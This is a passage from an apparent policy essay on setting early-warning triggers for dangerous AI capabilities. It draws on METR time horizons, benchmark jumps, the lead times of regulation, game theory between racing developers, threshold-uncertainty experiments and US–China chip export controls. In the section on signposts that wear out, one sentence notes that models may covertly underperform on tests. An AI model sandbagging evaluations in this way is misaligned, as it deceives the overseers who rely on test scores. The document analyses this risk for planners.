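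ErnestScribbler's blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) is more reassuring about the trend. It allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts that failed, and finds that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves were much less certain. A plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current rate. Even a 10% change in the doubling time matters, because it is in the exponent of the formula for the trigger. If the doubling time is 10% below 3.6 months, the trigger for an 18-month response is 1/47 of the threshold, and if it is 10% above, the trigger is 1/23.

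The formula also assumes that d stays constant, but d would shrink if AI systems sped up the research that produces their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, mainly presents evidence of this. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

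Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judged the best model's answer better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% by April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. Anthropic replies that research rarely depends on brilliant ideas and is mostly scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic sells these models and supplied both the data and the judge, so outside evidence counts for more.

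In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

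*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether AI progress could become a runaway loop, in which better AI does more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure of the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that the evidence for endless acceleration "could still go either way".

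If the ability doubles in 3.6 months now and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it doubles about 6.6 times in 18 months. To give 18 months' warning, the trigger would then have to be set at 1/96 of the threshold instead of 1/32. Officials who kept the old trigger would have less than 15 months. However many doublings there are, they would take no more than 36 months in total, so no trigger would work for a response that takes longer than that. Real growth would eventually reach some physical limit, but perhaps not before the threshold.

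### Jumps, and jumps that come from the measure

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an AI has to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A planner who set a trigger at 10% and checked scores twice a year could easily have missed the whole rise.

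Part of such a climb can come from how a test turns ability into a score. Suppose a game takes 100 moves and one wrong move loses it. A model that gets 95% of its moves right wins about 0.6% of games. At 99% it wins 37%, and at 99.65% it wins 70%. The score leaps even though the error rate falls gradually, from 5% to 0.35%. ARC Prize scores its test differently, but many long tasks also fail after a single mistake.

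A smooth fall in the underlying error rate should reassure a planner less than it seems to, because a cyberattack that needs 100 correct steps still goes abruptly from hopeless to likely to succeed. An AI planner could use the rate of mistakes per step as a signpost, much as the Thames planners follow spring tides instead of barrier closures. Tracking it would have given warning of the climb from under 1% while the score had barely moved.

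The time horizon is also a distorted measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

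Anthropic's own figures fit this pattern. Its models' time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that, which is 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second. Extending the first year's trend would have greatly overestimated growth in the second, because the models had just crossed the easy stretch. The same effect may explain part of METR's 2.9-month doubling time, which is measured from the models of 2024 onward.

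*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can call an AI model a big leap or a small step without a scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI. This is a good reason to distrust headlines about leaps. The trigger formula still works, because a planner only needs to know how long it takes to get from one reading to another on the same scale. But the planner cannot assume that the doubling time at the bottom of the scale will hold at the top.

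There is also evidence of smooth progress. METR's time horizons followed a fairly steady exponential trend from 2019 to 2025. Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that companies had greatly enlarged their training runs without producing any very large jumps. He put the doubling time of the horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought it plausible that AI would reach eight-hour tasks by then, but it had not.

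The trend changed most with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found the change mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. It warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

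In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses the same index to question whether AI assistance caused the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be advancing four times as fast as the original trend, and it is not. Anthropic may instead have got its gains from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. The distinction matters to planners because a late gain happens once, whereas a feedback loop would keep shortening the doubling time. METR's researchers saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, which is some reason to prefer their explanation, but outsiders cannot check how strong a reason it is.

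OpenAI's pretraining scores have prompted a similar argument. Cotra and Denain dated the sharp break in the scores' trend to February 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, and that a model released around March combined two years of stored-up research with computing power the company had not yet used. If so, the break is weak evidence about the future rate of improvement. It would still have surprised a planner, because the signpost stayed nearly flat for years while the means for a sudden improvement built up.

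The signposts also did not all depart from their trends at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why the pretraining scores departed from their trend when two broad indexes of ability, one of them Epoch's, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's pretraining curve in reply to OpenAI's. He calls the score an excellent tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

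New models also arrive one at a time, so regulators see even a smooth trend in steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. If ability can more than double from one model to the next, officials may first learn that AI has passed the trigger when it is already at more than twice that level. A cautious planner who wants 18 months' notice would then lower the trigger again, from 1/32 of the threshold to about 1/70.

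### Signposts that wear out

AI tests often have too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test can no longer tell them apart. METR's time horizon test had this problem by early 2026. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

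In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that the forecast already looked much too low by early March. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 13 months of progress. An official with a trigger at 27 hours could not have known whether AI had already passed it or was still most of a year away. That uncertainty would have taken up most of an 18-month lead time, and waiting for a better estimate would have used up the rest.

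METR has since added longer tasks, but these take a lot of expert work to make. If two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the attempts take 3,200 hours in total, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. That total doubles each time AI's time horizon doubles, and testers have less time to do the work if the doublings speed up.

Testers also have to decide how to run a model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. With a trigger at 80%, the choice of setup would determine whether anyone had to act. The higher figure seems the right one to use for safety, because malicious users will also pick the setup that works best. Models may also covertly underperform on tests, in which case scores would be lowest for the models officials most need to know about.

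Governments see only part of the evidence. Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its progress had not sped up apart from one step, but that the internal models refute this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published its conclusions anyway, with a list of what was missing. A regulator who had to defend a trigger in court could do little with such evidence. Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the best leading indicator of rapid gains, and think only the companies can measure it well. They also expect companies to hold back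 for fear of competitors and regulators, so they suggest that the industry agree on a common way to measure and share it.

All these faults could make officials act too late, but some critics think the popular measures would make them act far too early. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) supports this view with data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon forecasters infer from benchmarks is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

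The factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. If the danger depended on messy real work, a trigger based on benchmarks would go off about 18 months too soon, which happens to equal the whole lead time in the example. Other evidence supports Naam's general point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

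The right signpost depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system is like a benchmark task, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked and can try again. Running an AI research programme takes judgement over months, so the internal figures are probably the better guide. A single trigger for "dangerous AI" would come too late for one of these dangers and too early for the other, so planners need at least two.

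### How long the response takes

Researchers have studied the lead time much less than the doubling time, although the two matter equally in the formula. The best-documented case is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Act was halfway through the legislature. Lawmakers added rules for these models, and the rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

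Changing the Act can be quicker. The Commission can amend some provisions by itself, such as the computing threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but the European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object and can extend this to six. For other changes, it has to propose a new law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

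Other governments have moved faster. Chinese regulators published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Removing a safeguard can be faster still. President Trump revoked the American executive order on his first day in office. The next table uses the illustrative threshold of 160 hours to show where the trigger for each response would have to be set.

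| Response | Lead time | Trigger at a 7-month doubling time | Trigger at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures, from draft to effect | 4 months | 108 hours | 74 hours |
| The 18-month programme | 18 months | 27 hours | 5 hours |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT's release | 32 months | 7 hours | 20 minutes |

Early triggers are politically hard to act on, because the earlier a trigger comes, the less it looks like evidence of danger and the more anyone who acts on it seems to be overreacting. No legislature would have passed a law in 2024 because AI could do a task that took a programmer 20 minutes. The EU moves slowly because it consults 27 governments, and a faster law might well have been worse, as the late standards suggest. China's measures also mostly cover the content and training data of public services, so they asked less of companies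 than limits on the most capable models would.

RAND's exercises show what officials find hard when time is short. Girven describes one of the nine scenarios, Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months, while an American company says it has already done so and wants immediate support from Washington. RAND ran it six times. Participants repeatedly returned to the need for a credible way to check the company's claim, faster threat analysis and the ability to act quickly. In the terms of the formula, they could not tell whether AI had crossed the trigger, and they had no response ready if it had.

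In a second scenario, someone designs a virus with AI and accidentally releases it. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI had merely made biological attacks easier or had changed the threat completely, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

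A two-hour discussion cannot show how long a real decision would take, let alone a real law, and RAND does not offer the exercises as predictions. But if officials need to debate whether AI is a game changer before they can choose a response, they should do so before the trigger, because a debate held afterwards adds to the lead time the response needs.

The EU took 51 months to get from proposing the AI Act to binding duties for general-purpose models. Even the more cautious heads of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence sooner than that, in four years. If they are right, a country that started a similar law in 2026 and moved at the same pace would finish after it arrived.

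Sarma and colleagues advise officials to match the timing of each measure to the evidence it needs. Help for displaced workers can wait until employment figures start to change, because officials can see the harm growing and still act on it. Investment in research should continue regardless of forecasts. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, especially whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. For these measures, they want officials to track many imperfect indicators at once, much as financial traders do.

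Better measurements shorten the detection delay, but the response itself takes up most of the 18 months. Doing the slow part beforehand would save the most time. A legislature could pass the law and hire the evaluators now, and leave the power to order companies to stop dormant until the trigger is reached. If such an order took a month to carry out, the trigger could rise from 5 hours to 132 on the illustrative scale. Slowing development would also raise it, but by less. However, lawmakers would have to do the slow part without a trigger to justify it, which adaptive planning was supposed to make unnecessary.

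Even a one-month response needs a margin for the jump in time horizon from one model to the next. If each new model can have more than twice the time horizon of the last, the trigger should come down from 132 hours to about 59. That is still well above 27 hours, so a government that already had the law could wait for more evidence. But if the time horizon jumped from 50 hours to 200 between one model and the next, it would pass both the trigger and the threshold before officials had anything to react to, as in the sudden-jump case of the regret example. Only a test before the company started using the new model would catch the jump.

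## Whether a plan survives the responses of rivals

Anyone who sets a trigger with these formulas assumes that publishing it won't change how AI developers behave. That is a safe assumption about a river, but an AI company or a foreign government can read the plan and work around it.

Suppose a company promises to stop training more capable models once its best one reaches a time horizon of 60 hours. A competitor can exploit the promise by preparing to take the company's customers on the day it stops. If a regulator imposes the same limit on everybody, the competitor can evade it by testing its models in a setup that keeps their measured time horizon at 59 hours. The competitor can also make the same promise, which helps if it intends to follow through but does harm if it only wants the first company to stop.

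### Two developers and a shared risk

A small example with invented numbers shows how rivalry moves a trigger. Two developers each decide whether to continue building more capable AI or to stop. A developer that continues alone gains 10, and one that stops while its rival continues loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0. Each developer that continues also adds a probability q of a disaster in which each developer loses 100. With q at 5%, developer A's expected payoffs are as follows.

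| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −15 |
| A continues | 5 | −10 |

Whatever the rival does, A does better by continuing. The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and each expects to lose 10, when both would have got 0 by stopping. Continuing always gains A 10 before it counts the risk, and the risk that A adds lowers its expected payoff by 100q, so A stops only if q is above 10%. If the two could make a binding agreement, they would stop at any q above zero, because each one's competitive gain of 10 is the other's loss.

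A joint trigger of zero is unrealistic because AI also has benefits that do not come at a rival's expense. If these benefits are worth 4 to each developer that continues, a developer deciding alone stops when the risk q passes 14%, while two deciding together stop when it passes 2%. If the risk doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, developers deciding separately would stop about ten months later than developers deciding together.

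A cautious developer cannot close this gap by lowering its own trigger. If A stops at 5% and its rival does not, A expects to lose 15 instead of 10, and the disaster remains possible. This larger expected loss makes a promise to stop alone hard to keep, and Anthropic has dropped the one it made. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes the choice facing the United States and China as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each pushes ahead for fear that the other will gain a decisive edge.

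### When nobody knows the danger point

In the example both developers know q. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people share a danger but do not know exactly where it begins. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

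Eight of the ten groups reached 150. In each of the other two, one student gave far less than promised. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the loss uncertain, at between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. Mengesha, arguing for a registry of emergency plans, treats uncertainty about the harm and uncertainty about the threshold as equally damaging to cooperation, but in this experiment only uncertainty about the threshold damaged it.

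When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, every group failed. The average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77. Students in these groups proposed higher targets than before and pledged slightly more, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. Ten other groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss also failed.

The cause is easy to work out. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone gives 15 chips. A student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. Now suppose that it lies between 100 and 200 and everyone gives 20. Holding back one chip still saves €1, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs the student 15 cents, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid. So it pays to hold back that chip, and the next one. Full cooperation can sustain itself only if

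width of the uncertain range ≤ loss ÷ (cost of a chip − its direct return),

which here is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students divided into five sets of ten groups.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
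|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of escaping, but none had any chance in the slightly wider 140–160 condition.

An adaptive planner would hope to narrow the range by monitoring. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this in a ten-round game. Groups of six contributed money towards a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240, and members lost 90% of their remaining money if the group fell short. After five rounds, some groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132. Their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 61%, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning, but with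 ten groups of each kind the difference was not statistically reliable. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, left the chance at 38%. Groups that knew the threshold from the start had a 90% chance. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe, which was just $22 a person.

Nobody can locate the danger threshold for AI to within 10%. A single planner who misjudges it by a factor of ten loses about a year of warning, but several rivals facing the same uncertainty may never agree on a trigger. They may not even be able to assign probabilities to where the threshold lies. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values, although *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other researchers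 found no significant difference.

The students stood to lose only €15, however, and the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If each had stood to lose €95, full cooperation could have sustained itself across the whole range from 100 to 200. Relative to what it would give up by slowing down, a developer could lose far more in a catastrophe involving advanced AI than a student who lost €15, so rivals who believed in such a loss might cooperate despite wide uncertainty. These experiments have not tested that, and six of the ten groups in the 145–155 condition fell short of certain safety even though they could, in theory, have cooperated. Developers would also have to agree that the loss would be large, and many do not.

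### Cooperating against catastrophe

The students in the experiments mostly decided once, whereas AI developers decide every month and can respond to what their rivals did the month before. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. They wrote the paper in September 2026, as the heads of several AI companies were voicing support for a slower pace.

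In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a full race, and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety level, which represents progress in alignment research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. As the gap between the leading firm's capability and the safety level widens, the risk rises or stays the same. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

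The next step is to find strategies that neither firm would want to abandon, given what the other is doing. If disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is above the safety level, the result depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

As an invented example, suppose that racing adds 60% a year to a firm's own profit and takes 40% a year from its rival's, and that safety advances at half the speed of a race. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both move only as fast as safety, their profits grow by 10%. The first cutoff is the difference, the 10 percentage points of annual growth each firm gains when both race. The second is the 30 points of its own growth that a firm gives up by slowing to half speed while its rival races.

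| Rate of disaster while racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Both race |
| 10% to 30% a year | Both race or both pace themselves, and either can last |
| Above 30% a year | Both pace themselves, and a permanent race cannot last |

As with the two developers, the joint trigger is lower, at 10%, than the separate one, at 30%. Below the joint trigger, profit-seeking firms would race even at a yearly risk of ruin close to 10%, because the model includes only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to society would slow down more readily.

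In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about the safe outcome by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader slows until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Pacing lasts if each firm expects that both will race forever once either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat is enough whenever both firms earn at least as much from pacing together as from racing together, provided that the risk is low enough for racing to remain the best reply to a racing rival, since the threat would not otherwise be credible.

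Secrecy weakens pacing because a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before its rival notices and reacts. AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm can see what its rival has built. Their formulas give the longest delay at which pacing still holds, and the longest pause that two firms that are level with each other would accept if they were already above the safety level and had to wait for it to catch up. The table uses the growth rates above and a discount rate of 30% a year.

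| Rate of disaster while racing | Longest delay before rivals see a new model | Longest pause the firms would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 11% a year | 3 months | 3 months |
| 12% a year | 6 months | 5 months |
| 15% a year | 15 months | 12 months |
| 20% a year | 35 months | 19 months |

The second column is a strong argument for outside evaluators with access to internal models, one of the principles in Amodei's outline. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example of such an evaluator. These evaluators in effect shorten the delay, and a shorter delay lets the firms agree to slow down at a lower level of risk.

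The last column shows a risk of waiting for better evidence before negotiating. Suppose disaster would strike at a rate of 20% a year and safety research is two years behind. Both firms then prefer to keep racing, because a two-year pause costs too much profit and the danger continues while they wait. They might have agreed to stop a year earlier. So a joint trigger can come too late for the rivals to accept it, whether or not officials would still have time to respond.

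The model leaves out several things that would make agreement harder. It has two firms, while the real race has at least half a dozen. Both firms know the risk exactly and agree about it, but real AI companies disagree about how large it is. The firms also know the safety level, whereas the students in Magdeburg stopped cooperating as soon as the threshold became uncertain. The students, however, had no way to punish each other. Fudenberg and Koh suspect their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

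### Chips, data centres and export rules

The two countries have already made a series of such moves over the chips used to train AI. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It has expanded the controls since then "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). From November 2023 it required a licence to sell such chips to companies headquartered in China, even if they operated in another country (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

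However, Chinese companies could rent time on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and use them over the internet. The rules governed the sale of physical chips, and these chips never went to China.

The US government also left a gap in its own controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule governing access to AI chips worldwide, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this created an opening for Chinese firms outside China, and that nobody knows how many chips went through it in the following year. In January 2026 the government deliberately loosened the controls. It had normally refused licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but it began to judge applications one by one, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. On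 31 May the government confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied.

In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the aim was to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of computing power on the government's scale, equal to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". US companies are exempt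 if their suppliers report the shipments. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media are also exempt.

The rule's threshold is published, so rivals can already look for ways to stay under it. Officials expected one of these, so the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them passing the limit. It could use those 7,000 chips to answer its customers' questions, but it could not combine them in one large training run without linking the sites. Companies also have a new reason to describe their work as a recommendation system.

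China's proposal came a month before the November rule, so it cannot have been a reply to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They include models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and models with certain world-leading abilities, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The second criterion would cover a strong model built just under the size limit. But foreign customers could still use restricted models through a website or an app, the kind of remote access that the United States has since restricted for its chips.

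The motives for the draft are also disputed. PBS News quotes an analyst who sees it as a response to Western restrictions on technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the ministry's position that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. In June, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. By July, Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's best models. Each government had its own reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how far either government's actions caused the other's.

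The rental of chips abroad is the clearest example of a rival responding to a plan. A planner in 2022 might have chosen the number of advanced chips shipped to China as a signpost for Chinese AI capability. The plan's export controls then made that number misleading, because they gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips elsewhere. Shipments could fall while rentals, which the signpost did not count, rose.

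Supporters of adaptive planning could fairly say that the United States monitored the results and changed course, as their method recommends. The controls also seem to have worked to some extent, since AsiaOne credits them with helping to keep American companies ahead. But 49 months passed between the first controls and the rule on renting. Even at the slowest of METR's doubling times, AI's time horizon doubled seven times while officials were closing one route. Officials caused part of the delay themselves by choosing not to enforce one rule and loosening another. A plan that expected rivals to respond would have included the rule on renting from the start, or at least had a draft ready to issue as soon as rentals grew.

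### When joint triggers can hold

Agreement between rivals is still possible. In the two-developer example, each could promise to stop once the other had verifiably stopped. If the rival refuses, both continue and expect to lose 10, as they would have without the promise. If the rival accepts, both get 0. The promise changes the result because neither developer has to stop alone.

Repeated dealings can do the same without a contract. Suppose the two developers face their choice every quarter, and each discounts payoffs by 10% a quarter. With q at 5%, a developer that secretly continues gains 5 a quarter until its rival finds out, and loses 10 a quarter after that, when both continue. It ends up worse off if the rival finds out within ten quarters. Faster discovery also allows the joint trigger to come earlier. If the rival finds out within one quarter, an agreement to stop can hold at any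 risk above about 0.5%. If discovery takes ten quarters, the risk has to be nearly 5%, which is still half the 10% at which each would stop alone.

An agreement between developers depends on their expecting to deal with each other again. If one of them thinks the race will be over in a few months and values the next quarter half as much as this one, its rival has to discover cheating within a single quarter for the agreement to hold. Companies that believe no one can catch up with the first to automate AI research have little to fear from what a rival might do later. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach while developers still expect a long contest. Faster AI progress makes an agreement more urgent but also harder to keep.

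Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a different kind of enforcement for climate change. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. In the example, a developer that continues alone at 5% ends up 5 better off. If other countries took away trade worth more than 5 from any developer that continued while its rival stopped, both developers would prefer to stop, as long as each expected the other to stop. They would still race if both expected a race, so the penalty needs to be combined with an agreement.

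Export controls on chips could serve this purpose, since the United States controls something that China wants. According to Stan, the November rule threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. But the published accounts of the rule describe nothing that China could do to have it lifted. A penalty that applies whatever the rival does may slow it down, but gives it no reason to hold back. Under the treaty on the ozone layer, by contrast, any country could escape the trade restrictions by joining.

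Smaller steps can also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate threshold halfway through the game, which modestly raised their chance of reaching the final one. In another, by Tavoni and colleagues, pledges during the game let richer players signal that they would make up for poorer ones, and success became much more likely. Players knew the thresholds in both experiments. For AI, agreeing on a series of low limits would replace the unknown threshold with known ones. But the Magdeburg groups chose targets too, and failed because nothing happened to students who ignored them. The other parties to an agreed limit have to respond predictably when somebody crosses it.

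In September 2026, the United States and China took a first step by setting up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to AsiaOne. Both proposed or imposed new controls within two months, but rivals often keep talking while they compete. The channel covers events that have already happened, but a joint trigger would need shared measurements of what each side is about to build.

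Those measurements would have to be good, because the agreement is enforced by threatening the race it is meant to prevent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, any departure sets off a race that never ends. If the yearly risk of disaster is 15%, such a race has about an even chance of causing a disaster within five years. Measurement error could lead one side to start the race by mistake. METR's uncertainty range for a single model covered about 13 months of progress, enough to make a compliant rival appear to be cheating. A milder threat would reduce the damage from a false alarm. In the quarterly example, one quarter of retaliation is enough to deter cheating that is discovered within a quarter, but if discovery takes five quarters, the retaliation must last five as well.

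## Whether waiting keeps options open when errors cannot be undone

A developer that delays a dangerous step falls behind its rivals, but hopes to learn something that outweighs the loss. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out when that hope is reasonable. Their reasoning supports pathways planners' habit of leaving the largest works until last, but it depends on a condition that AI may not meet.

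### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea that waiting keeps options open when a decision cannot be undone. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated it in its simplest form. A landowner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land is worth developed and undeveloped. An owner who waited can still choose either option, but one who has already developed the land cannot.

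Fisher compares this with ignoring the chance to learn, as he says generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done. They work out what each choice is worth on average and pick the better one today. The difference is the option value, the gain from putting off an irreversible step until more is known:

option value = average payoff from choosing once the facts are known − payoff of the choice that is best on average.

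The value of learning the facts before choosing is never negative, because someone who knows them can still make the choice that looked best beforehand. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk.

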